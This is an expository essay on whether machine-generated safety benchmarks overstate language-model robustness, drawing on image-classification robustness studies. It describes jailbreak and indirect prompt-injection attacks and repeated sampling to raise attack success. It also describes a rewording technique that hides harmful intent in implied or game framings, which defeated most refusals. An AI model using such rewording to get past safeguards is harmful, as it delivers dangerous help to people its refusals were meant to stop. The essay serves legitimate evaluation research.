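# Do machine-generated safety benchmarks overstate the robustness of language models?

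## What a safety pass rate measures

A safety benchmark for language models is a set of test prompts with a rule for grading the replies. Most of the prompts are requests that a model ought to refuse, such as for help with malware or fraud. Many benchmarks also wrap the request in an attack, which is text meant to get the model past its refusal. The pass rate is the share of test items on which the model behaves safely. Research papers usually report the complement, the attack success rate, which is the share of items on which an attack produces the unsafe behaviour, so a pass rate of 98% is the same result as an attack success rate of 2%.

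In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that researchers routinely use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix has worked. They argue that the evidence often doesn't support these claims. Language models now write many of the test items and grade many of the answers, so part of the doubt is about the models used for testing.

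Two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injections, come up throughout this field. A jailbreak is user input designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text meant to override the model's legitimate instructions. A user can type an injection directly, or an outsider can plant it in material the model will read later, such as a web page or a company's database. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) classes the planted kind as indirect prompt injection.

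### From human testers to machine testers

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, and either people or models can do it. Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s that were meant to anticipate Soviet moves. For language models, red teaming long meant asking people to provoke them. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks gathered this way at the AI company Anthropic. Such work is expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases. Crowd workers also tend to fall back on templates, as Purpura and colleagues point out, so a bigger budget does not always widen coverage.

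In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, then used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. A one-line prompt for a list of questions to ask someone yielded half a million distinct questions, and the chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%). Some of these were failures that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases that most often marked an offensive reply, 37 appeared nowhere in a comparison set of human-written adversarial dialogues. The team made modest claims for the method. They wrote that if no question had drawn a harmful reply, that would have been evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases", and in DeepMind's announcement Perez and colleagues described the method as one component among many.

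Finding failures is a different task from counting them, although much the same tools can do both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, observes that open-ended red teaming changes its own test distribution as it discovers new attacks. A benchmark meant to compare models, however, has to keep its procedure fixed.

### How a benchmark produces its number

Benchmark developers first collect requests for harmful help. They may then wrap each request in one or more attacks; without this step, the test covers only people who ask openly. Next they filter out duplicates, questions that turn out to be harmless, or items too easy to tell one model from another. The model under test answers the remaining items, and a judge, the model or classifier that decides whether a response was harmful, marks each answer 1 or 0. People can also do the grading, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls human evaluation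 prohibitively expensive at the scale of current testing. The final score is the average of these marks.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, one of the most detailed accounts of such a procedure, write the final step as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is a harmful behaviour, the xᵢ are the N test prompts meant to elicit it, and f(xᵢ) is the model's reply. The judge c returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The pass rate is 1 − ASR.

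Each part of the formula depends on choices that can change the result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found sources of noise at every stage of evaluation, from the choice of requests to the judge. One source is the length of the reply. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of words the model may produce before grading could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% under older grading rules, and earlier papers had not standardised it. Another is the definition of success. In HarmBench, a reply counts as a safety failure if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the code it wrote would not run, because the rule is meant to measure willingness rather than competence.

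The number of tries probably matters most. A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so a tester can take one reply per request, or take many and count the item as a failure if any is harmful. If a request draws a harmful reply with probability p on one try, it draws at least one in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison that allowed one attack method 392 tries and the other only one. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds about 98% of the time. They also ran 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. An earlier study had reported an attack success rate of 31% on those requests with one reply each. With 50 replies each, and the randomness of the model's output turned up, the rate was 83%. The pass rate therefore fell from 69% to 17% without a new attack,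 though the gap is approximate because the judges were not identical.

### Three senses of "machine-generated"

A model can write a benchmark's requests, an algorithm can generate its attacks, or a model can judge the responses. Each can happen without the others, but writers often treat them as one. Three well-documented test sets combine them in different ways.

A language model generated the requests in AdvBench from human-written examples. For *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote 100 harmful strings and 50 harmful instructions themselves. In each round, they then showed five examples to an uncensored variant of the open model Vicuna and had it write ten more. The finished set has 500 strings, which an attack must get the target model to reproduce exactly, and 500 instructions, which it must get the model to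 follow.

Several researchers wrote HarmBench's behaviours by hand, guided by GPT-4's summary of four AI companies' usage policies. They then made several passes to change or drop any behaviours that ordinary people might want for innocent reasons. The final benchmark has 510 behaviours, 110 of which come with an image.

Machines do nearly everything in the more recent *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026). A language model writes adversarial prompts from a public database of recorded AI incidents, along with reworded variants, and automatic checks discard prompts that are off topic or badly made. Three small models try the candidates, and their results are used to steer the next round of writing away from trivially easy items. A larger panel of models then answers the whole pool, and an algorithm picks the items that best separate the models. Finally, two human annotators labelled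 a sample of 200 safety prompts, with a three-way agreement of 93.5%. This audit is fairly reassuring, but nobody read and corrected every item.

For several models, the generated prompts were much harder than the existing tests. GPT-4o scored 97.3% on a leaderboard of fixed safety tests and 68.0% on the generated prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93.8% to 51.7%. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 85.6% to 99.1%. The individual scores need some caution, because an appendix to the same paper lists GPT-4o at 42.0% under the main judge, and Gemma-3-27B at 13.5%, compared with 85.5% in the main ranking. The leaderboard also averages refusal tests with tests of whether the output contains offensive language. Still, a machine-generated test is not necessarily easy, since a pipeline that selects for difficulty can produce a hard one.

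The sets divide differently when grouped by how their attacks are produced. AdvBench lists goals but contains no attacks, and Zou and colleagues used a search algorithm to find text that defeated the models' refusals. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on the human-written behaviours in HarmBench. Most were automated, but they included jailbreaks that people had devised and a baseline of plain requests. A typical HarmBench score therefore combines human requests with machine attacks. *SSP-Bench* has no separate attack stage because its generator builds the adversarial framing into the prompt.

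Scoring AdvBench's strings takes no judgement, because each string either appears in the output or does not. For AdvBench's instructions, Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply and acknowledged that a human might have to decide. Mazeika and colleagues list the method in use as a search for fixed phrases. HarmBench uses a version of Llama 2 13B that its makers trained to judge outputs, which agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, and a text-matching program for copyright cases. *SSP-Bench* uses a large open-weight safety classifier. A finding about the stilted prose of machine-written requests would therefore apply to AdvBench but not to HarmBench's requests. If model judges proved unreliable, that would affect HarmBench's results but hardly change those for AdvBench's strings.

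### Robustness, and what it means to overstate it

Robustness is a model's resistance to the attacks it will face, including the strongest. A pass rate is the model's average result on a list of tests chosen in advance, so it doesn't necessarily reflect the model's robustness.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the measured rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a threat model. A threat model has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and how often, and what the attackers know and can do. The estimate is good if the test items resemble those goals, the test conditions resemble the attackers' conditions, and the judge applies the intended standard. Many published studies never state the threat model, so readers cannot tell exactly what the rate estimates.

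Averaging over attacks causes a further problem because it combines attacks that work with attacks that fail, while an attacker who knows which ones work will use those. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and found that every one had poor robustness against at least one attack. Perez and colleagues noted early on that an adversary needs only one attack to succeed, so a defender has to stop them all.

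Their chatbot's results also show how much the pass rate depends on the questioner. The chatbot passed 96.3% of the time on the half-million generated questions. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offence, the same chatbot, judged by the same classifier, passed less than 60% of the time. Of the new questions, 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what one would do if invisible. The first figure measures how the chatbot handles fairly ordinary small talk, and the second measures how it handles a questioner that repeatedly exploits one weakness, so neither measures its robustness as a whole.

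A pass rate overstates robustness when it is higher than the model's resistance to a particular class of attackers, so the claim has to name that class. Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to GPT-4, which complied with 8.0% of them when the wording was bare. When they tried several ready-made attack texts and counted a success if any one worked, it complied with 46.9%. The 92% pass rate was therefore accurate for people who only ask, but 39 percentage points too high for people who have those texts.

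### A worked example

Suppose a model fails 20 of 1,000 items and its developer reports a pass rate of 98%. By chance alone, that figure could be off by about one percentage point. Errors from other sources can be much larger, and adding more items of the same kind would not reduce them.

The score could be too high because most of the items are easy. If every current model refuses 900 of them because they are crude or familiar from training, all 20 failures are among the other 100, and the model passes only 80% of these more informative items. Weak attacks can also inflate the score. If the test made one attempt per item, and each of the 980 requests answered safely had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on any further attempt, someone who tried each of those requests 50 more times would succeed on about two in five. The pass rate against that person would be about 59%. The judge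 may also have missed some harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can happen when only the style of the reply changes. If the judge caught only half of the harmful answers, there were really 40 failures and the pass rate should have been 96%.

The pass rate could also be too low, because some requests labeled harmful are harmless. Among the ten prompts that one published set filed under forbidden political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation of the policy in question, seven borderline cases and two plainly harmless questions. If 15 of the 20 failures were sensible answers to harmless questions, the model failed 5 of the remaining 985 items, and its pass rate should be 99.5%. False alarms by the judge also lower the pass rate. They have a large effect when the pass rate is high, because nearly all the answers are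 safe and each could be wrongly flagged. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would report about 20 failures in 1,000 for a model with no failures.

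## What image classification learned about artificial test sets

Before language models had safety benchmarks, researchers in image classification were arguing about whether artificial tests predict real performance. A classifier names the object in a photograph, and its accuracy is the share of photographs it names correctly, much like the pass rate in safety testing. The usual robustness test was to damage existing photographs with software and measure how much accuracy a classifier lost. Other researchers then collected new, undamaged photographs and tested whether the classifiers that handled the damage best also handled the new photographs best.

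Most of this work uses ImageNet, a large set of web photographs in 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" and "throne".

### Damaged photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known artificial test. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, including several sorts of noise and blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five strengths, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The original labels still apply because the corruptions don't change what is in the photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on the test to "indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions were so varied. They also asked researchers not to train on these corruptions.

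"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" set the average error of AlexNet, an early neural network, on corrupted images at 100. On that scale, the much later ResNet-50 scored 76.7. But ResNet-50 was also better at undamaged photographs, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so its lower score did not necessarily mean that corruption affected it less. The paper found almost no progress from one generation of networks to the next when it counted only the extra errors that corruption caused.

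ImageNet-C measures an average. For a classifier f, a photograph x with the label y, and corruptions c from a set C, the quantity is

E over c in C of P(f(c(x)) = y)

A separate line of work looks at the worst case. An adversarial example is a photograph that an algorithm has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a particular classifier gets it wrong. Robustness to such changes is

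min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y)

where δ is the change and b is the limit on its size. New attacks often broke the proposed defences quickly, but training on adversarial examples remained one of the main ways to make a classifier more robust. In both cases somebody defines the alteration in advance and applies it to a photograph that the benchmark already has.

### New photographs from an old recipe

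By contrast, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNetV2, from 10,000 unaltered photographs. They returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr, took pictures from about the same years as the originals, and gave crowd workers nearly the same selection task. Every model did worse on the new set, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, whereas chance accounts for about one point in a test set of that size. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

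The models nevertheless finished in almost the same order, and a straight line described the relation well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point that models gained on the old ImageNet set came with slightly more than one point on the new set. This slope is evidence against the explanation that researchers' years of tuning against the same photographs had merely fitted the models to them. If it had, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old.

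Recht and colleagues traced much of the drop to how people select photographs. For each candidate, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They then drew three test sets from the same pool and removed wrong labels by hand. On the photographs with the highest selection frequencies, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet. On the set that matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, they scored 11.8 points lower. Changing the selection rule therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, although the labels were correct in all three sets. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the comparison, excluding AlexNet and its closest equivalents.

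Even the matching was biased. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noted that only about ten workers had rated each photograph, so every selection frequency was a noisy estimate. Flickr's raw pool probably has more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, so a Flickr picture with a high rating is more likely to have got it by luck. They compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times, after which a few will seem to match coins that always land heads. When they collected 40 ratings per photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

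This matters for any comparison between machine-generated and human-refined test sets, because people who check a test set also set its difficulty, often unintentionally. If a model scores lower on the checked version, the checkers' selection rule may explain part of the drop. However, the correction gives no reason to doubt the models' ranking, which the larger comparison that followed relied on.

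### Whether artificial robustness transfers

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of test in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, running 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with some feature meant to make them robust (such as training on distorted or adversarial images), and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

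A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the test items and the inputs a model receives elsewhere. Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their synthetic shifts were image corruptions (including those in ImageNet-C), a version of ImageNet redrawn in the textures of paintings, and adversarial attacks with four settings.

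They used seven natural shifts. One was ImageNetV2, and another was ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Two sets were made up of single video frames. Two more used groups of neighbouring frames from the same videos, which look alike to people, and counted a model as correct only if it got every frame in the group right. The seventh was ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier model had got wrong. People had checked the labels in all seven sets, so an ideal classifier should lose little or no accuracy on them.

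To compare models fairly, Taori and colleagues first had to separate robustness from general skill. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is slightly ahead on the shifted test, yet it has lost 14 points and the other only 5. Ranking the two by their shifted scores would give credit for robustness to a model that is simply better at ordinary photographs. Their solution is a measure called effective robustness:

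ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test. The function β predicts an ordinary model's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimate β by fitting a line, on a rescaled axis, through the models without special robustness training. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

The example doesn't specify β, but the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 can serve as a substitute. By that line, an ordinary model that scores 80% on the standard test should score 68.6% on the shifted one, so the model that scored 75% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of +6.4 points. An ordinary model that scores 90% on the standard test should score 79.7% on the shifted one, so the model that scored 76% has an effective robustness of −3.7 points.

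A positive ρ doesn't by itself make a training method useful, because the method could make a model worse on both tests and still leave it above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a given model. A method is useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

They found that very few methods managed this on natural photographs. Standard accuracy alone predicted the results of ordinary models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and nearly as well on ObjectNet (0.95). Many models with special training had substantial effective robustness to the synthetic changes, but on the natural sets most scored about what their standard accuracy predicted. The table shows how closely the models' robustness to synthetic changes correlated with their effective robustness on four natural sets.

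| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. The correlation is higher for the video sets, but Taori and colleagues did not settle why. Overall, they concluded that there is often little to no transfer from synthetic to natural robustness.

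The synthetic tests were hard for ordinary models, which score much lower on corrupted photographs than on clean ones, but the tests overstated what the robustness methods had achieved. In many cases, a large gain on ImageNet-C was a real improvement on that benchmark but did not extend beyond it.

Some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted results on the new, natural photographs better than the average of all corruptions did. But Taori and colleagues found that models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. Training on one corruption mostly helped with that corruption. So a test that is a fair indicator can stop being one once models are trained for it.

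Two models with the same average score may behave quite differently under heavy corruption. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that applies gradually increasing changes to synthetic images, found that the ranking of models depends on how strong the change is. The ranking also changed across seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption.

### The exceptions

Only more varied training data helped across several natural shifts. The gains were small on ImageNetV2 and the other newly collected sets. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Using more images didn't always help, since one model trained on 300 million had an effective robustness of −0.23. Taori and colleagues also trained models on fractions of ImageNet, from half down to a thirty-second, and effective robustness didn't change.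 They suggest that the variety or quality of labels may matter, but their experiments could not confirm this or rule it out.

Training on adversarial examples teaches a model to ignore small differences, so it makes sense that it helped with neighbouring video frames, where the task is to stay consistent across tiny changes. Effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But the training also lowered general accuracy so much that relative robustness was negative on average, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for versions of ResNet-50. The ordinary model would usually have given more correct answers on those videos.

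Artificial training succeeded more clearly on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining two methods that train on artificially altered images gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7, and its relative robustness was also positive, at 5.7. Artificial training can evidently carry over to some real changes, but it is difficult to know which ones before collecting the real data.

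Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. That rate fell by about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The figure for data isn't adjusted for model size, though larger models also tend to have larger training sets. The best model failed 10.3% of the time, and the next-best models from another family were trained on roughly 155 times as much data. This supports the earlier suspicion that the choice of data matters more than the amount, although several of the alterations were themselves synthetic.

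The mismatch between the two kinds of test persists. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of training methods for vision transformers (a newer type of network), reports that its models rank differently on natural shifts than on ImageNet-C. The comparison uses a single training run for two of the methods, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Photographs that one model got wrong

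ImageNet-A consists of real, unaltered photographs, selected mostly by an algorithm. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They ran ten crops of each picture through two versions of ResNet-50, and discarded the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This method, called adversarial filtering, keeps only the test items that a chosen reference model gets wrong.

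For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, and 8,925 survived the filter. Limiting how often the same mistake could appear left 1,452. They then picked 80 by hand, checking that each was clear and showed only one of the classes. The full set has 7,500 photographs, and they estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the images correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The score is low mostly because of the filter, which had removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures before scoring. It doesn't measure how often ResNet-50 fails on dragonflies in general.

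Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The results formed a line with a bend they call a knee. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, compared with about 1.1 on ImageNetV2, which was not filtered against a model.

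The choice of reference model determines where the bend falls. Below the bend, the test can't separate a poor classifier from a mediocre one, since both score almost nothing. Above it, modest general progress looks like a breakthrough. Taori and colleagues describe the same thing happening with text in Swag, a test of common sense whose makers had filtered out the questions that existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% at publication, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

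Filtered test sets are still useful because they can reveal weaknesses that many models share, along with those specific to the model used for filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that networks that had played no part in the filtering, including vision transformers, also did poorly on the photographs. The best vision transformer reached 28.2% accuracy. Filtered sets can also show when gains on synthetic tests don't carry over. Training on images with textures taken from artworks greatly improved robustness to corruptions but raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points.

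Filtered text may not work as well. Hendrycks and colleagues note that in language tasks, items that defeat one model often fail to defeat others, even weaker ones. A hard subset of safety prompts could therefore reflect the weaknesses of the model used to filter it more than ImageNet-A does. In either case, a low score on a filtered set doesn't show how often a model fails in use, and a later model may score high only because it differs from the model used as the filter.

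### When the training data already contains the test

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar images because ImageNet itself had few blurred or snow-covered pictures. Later models learned from billions of images gathered from the web with little filtering. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression as in ImageNet-C. If a model trained on that collection does well on ImageNet-C, we can't tell from the score whether it has learned to handle unfamiliar images or saw similar damage in training.

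For LAION-C, Li and colleagues designed six distortions, stranger than the ones in ImageNet-C, to replace them. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and another covers it with stickers. By a statistical measure of distance, these images were further from the web collection than ImageNet-C's were (about 70, compared with 40). The team then tested 58 models. As the distortions grew more severe, the models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C but fell much further on LAION-C. Their scores were also close together on ImageNet-C and more spread out on LAION-C.

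The new test showed that models had become better at generalising, even though high scores on ImageNet-C were no longer evidence of it. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. Only a few years before, people had been far ahead. A contaminated benchmark can therefore give a correct impression, but only a fresh test can establish whether it does.

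Li and colleagues also showed how easily training on the test's own distortions raises a score. One large model got 24.6% on the sticker images and 45.2% on the mosaics. After training on ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions, it got 67.4% and 80.6%. They trained it this way to prove the images were solvable, and they suspect the model picked up cues people would not use. Someone who saw only the later scores would think the model was much more robust.

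Li and colleagues had to use highly artificial distortions to find ones that web-scale models had not seen. Cameras are unlikely to produce a mosaic of other photographs, for example. Unseen distortions are a cleaner test of generalisation, but they are further from the conditions in which people use the models. Good scores on the old corruptions also don't show that models can handle ordinary damage. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on images with nine kinds of everyday edit, such as compression and brightness changes. They found that the models' numerical summaries of the images were generally not robust to these edits, and that applications relying on the summaries became less accurate.

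### Evidence that artificial tests do work

Not everyone has found such a gap. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in normal weather, on two kinds of images. The first were Cityscapes pictures with the ImageNet-C corruptions applied at medium strength. The second came from ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

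Average scores on the two tests correlated at 0.759, and Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. But the result depended heavily on the type of damage. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), even though it looks different to a person. Artificial fog was a poor guide to real fog (0.349), and a worse one than artificial frost (0.680). Artificial brightness changes were a poor guide to night (0.270).

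Much of the disagreement with Taori and colleagues comes from using different measures. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores. A model that is better at segmentation overall tends to do better in both artificial and real snow, and that alone produces a correlation. Effective robustness, the measure Taori and colleagues used, removes this effect. The Agnihotri study therefore supports using artificial damage to choose between models, but it doesn't show that a method which helps against artificial damage will help in the real world beyond improving general skill.

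The tasks also differed. Agnihotri and colleagues compared simulated weather with real weather in similar street scenes, whereas ImageNetV2 contains no particular kind of damage to simulate. Agnihotri and colleagues' models had all trained on the same street scenes in typical weather, so the contamination that Li and colleagues describe was probably a smaller problem.

An earlier study, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), suggests that the choice of corruptions also matters. Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, such that training against one corruption tended to help with others in the same group. They assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random. The average correlation with results on ObjectNet was 0.695 for benchmarks with six corruptions from only two groups, 0.757 for those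 with six corruptions from all six groups, and 0.796 for those with 18 corruptions from all six. They measured robustness as the drop in accuracy, without a fitted baseline, and used 21 models, so their correlations are not directly comparable with those of Taori and colleagues. But the comparison among their own benchmarks is sound, and it favours testing a variety of corruptions over testing the same weakness repeatedly.

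### What carries over to language models

A test can rank models correctly and still misstate how well they perform. Classifiers scored more than ten points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set, but their ranking barely changed. A machine-generated safety benchmark could likewise identify the safer of two language models and be far off about how often either one fails. Agreement between two benchmarks' rankings therefore doesn't show that a 98% pass rate is accurate.

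The method of Taori and colleagues would also transfer fairly directly. One could measure many language models on a machine-generated set and on a set of real attacks, fit a line to the scores, and see whether a particular defence lifts a model above it. Safety testing would also need harmless requests that the model ought to answer as a control, because a model that refuses everything passes both tests perfectly. ImageNet doesn't have this problem, since a classifier that gives the same answer to every photograph is right only about once in a thousand.

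Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A synthetic image test usually starts from a real photograph. Its nearest equivalent is a human-written request inside an automated attack, as in HarmBench. When a language model writes the request itself, as in most of AdvBench, the test does not start from a real request and could differ from real ones in ways that no list of corruptions covers. Taori and colleagues cite some evidence from a much simpler text setting, in which Belinkov and Bisk also found limited transfer between artificial and natural word substitutions.

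A bigger difference is that harmful requests are harder to label than photographs. Image labels have problems too. Recht and colleagues found that many ImageNet classes have no exact definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped classes that overlap and had graduate students memorise the rest. Still, people can usually agree on whether a picture shows a dragonfly, and blurring the picture doesn't change the answer. Whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking, what they already know and which policy applies, and rewording a harmful request can make it harmless. A lower pass rate on reworded prompts may therefore reflect changed requests as much as a fragile model. Having people check the prompts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

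Finally, an attacker who uses language can write anything, at any length, and try again after a refusal. The image tests were narrower, because b in the formula limited the adversarial images and the corruptions came from a fixed list of 15. The natural shifts in the image studies also didn't adapt to the classifier, whereas people who write jailbreaks change their approach when the old one stops working. A model's pass rate on even a carefully checked collection of real attacks can therefore overstate how well it will resist later ones.

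## How the wording of test prompts differs from real attacks

Many requests in safety benchmarks name the crime outright, asking, for example, how to commit identity theft or how to do something illegal "without getting caught". Someone planning a crime has good reason to word the request more carefully, because a chatbot that recognises the plan will probably refuse. If a model has learned to refuse whenever certain words appear, it can do well on the benchmark and still help people who avoid those words. Its pass rate would then overstate its robustness to carefully worded attacks.

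Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, made this criticism of two of the most widely used benchmarks, the largely machine-written AdvBench and the hand-written HarmBench. They examined the prompts' wording, then reworded the prompts to see whether models would still refuse.

### Loaded words and near-copies

Golchin and Wetter pooled two sets of test prompts and listed the 40 most frequent words, along with the 40 most frequent two-word and three-word phrases. Some of the phrases are alarming on their own, such as "steal sensitive information". Others are ordinary and sound suspicious only in a harmful request, such as "step-by-step instructions". They call all of these "triggering cues" and argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write so openly.

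The lists show that this wording is common in the benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence that it is unrealistic, because any collection of requests for help with crimes will contain many words for crimes. Before counting, Golchin and Wetter removed common words and instructions such as "write" and "create", which made the loaded words more prominent in what was left. They don't report how many prompts contain a cue. They also didn't count the same phrases in a collection of real attacks, so the word counts don't test their claim about how attackers write, though it is plausible.

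The prompts also repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter had a language model turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists in pairs on a scale where 1 means identical. At a similarity of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a near-copy elsewhere in the set, and over 11% still had one at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Many AdvBench prompts share their opening words, which raises their similarity scores, although Golchin and Wetter chose a model meant to limit that effect. HarmBench had far fewer near-copies. At the 0.85 threshold, 16% of its prompts had one, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

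Near-copies of a prompt reduce the effective sample size and give extra weight to the requests they repeat. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest, so they raise the pass rate if the repeated requests are easy to refuse and lower it if they are hard. Golchin and Wetter expect them to inflate scores but don't compare pass rates on AdvBench with and without the copies, so the size and even the direction of the effect are unknown.

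### Removing the overt wording

For their main experiment, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group with a similarity above 0.9. This cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207 and left all 200 of HarmBench's standard requests. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reword each request so that it implied the harmful aim without stating it, often by moving it to an invented setting such as a game. They gave both versions to ten models. They later replaced one model with its successor and repeated the experiment on 288 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark they had not used to develop the method. The table gives the average attack success rates.

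| Test set | Requests | Original wording | After one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The average pass rate on AdvBench therefore fell from 96% to 12%, and every model's rate dropped. GPT-4o behaved safely on all 207 of the original AdvBench requests but gave harmful answers to 81% of the reworded ones. The failure rate of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a reputation for refusing too many harmless requests, rose from 2% to 80%. One would expect a model that responds more to wording than to purpose to refuse harmless requests and help with disguised harmful ones.

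The rewording also changed how the models ranked. With HarmBench's original wording, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the safest of the ten, each failing on 0.5% of requests. After the rewording they were the two least safe, failing on 89% and 83%. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.2 on AdvBench and −0.1 on HarmBench, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance, because many of the models' scores were close together. Still, the ranking was less stable than on ImageNetV2, where it barely changed. If the reworded requests resemble real attacks, the original ones are a poor guide even to which model is safer.

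### Vocabulary, intent and setting

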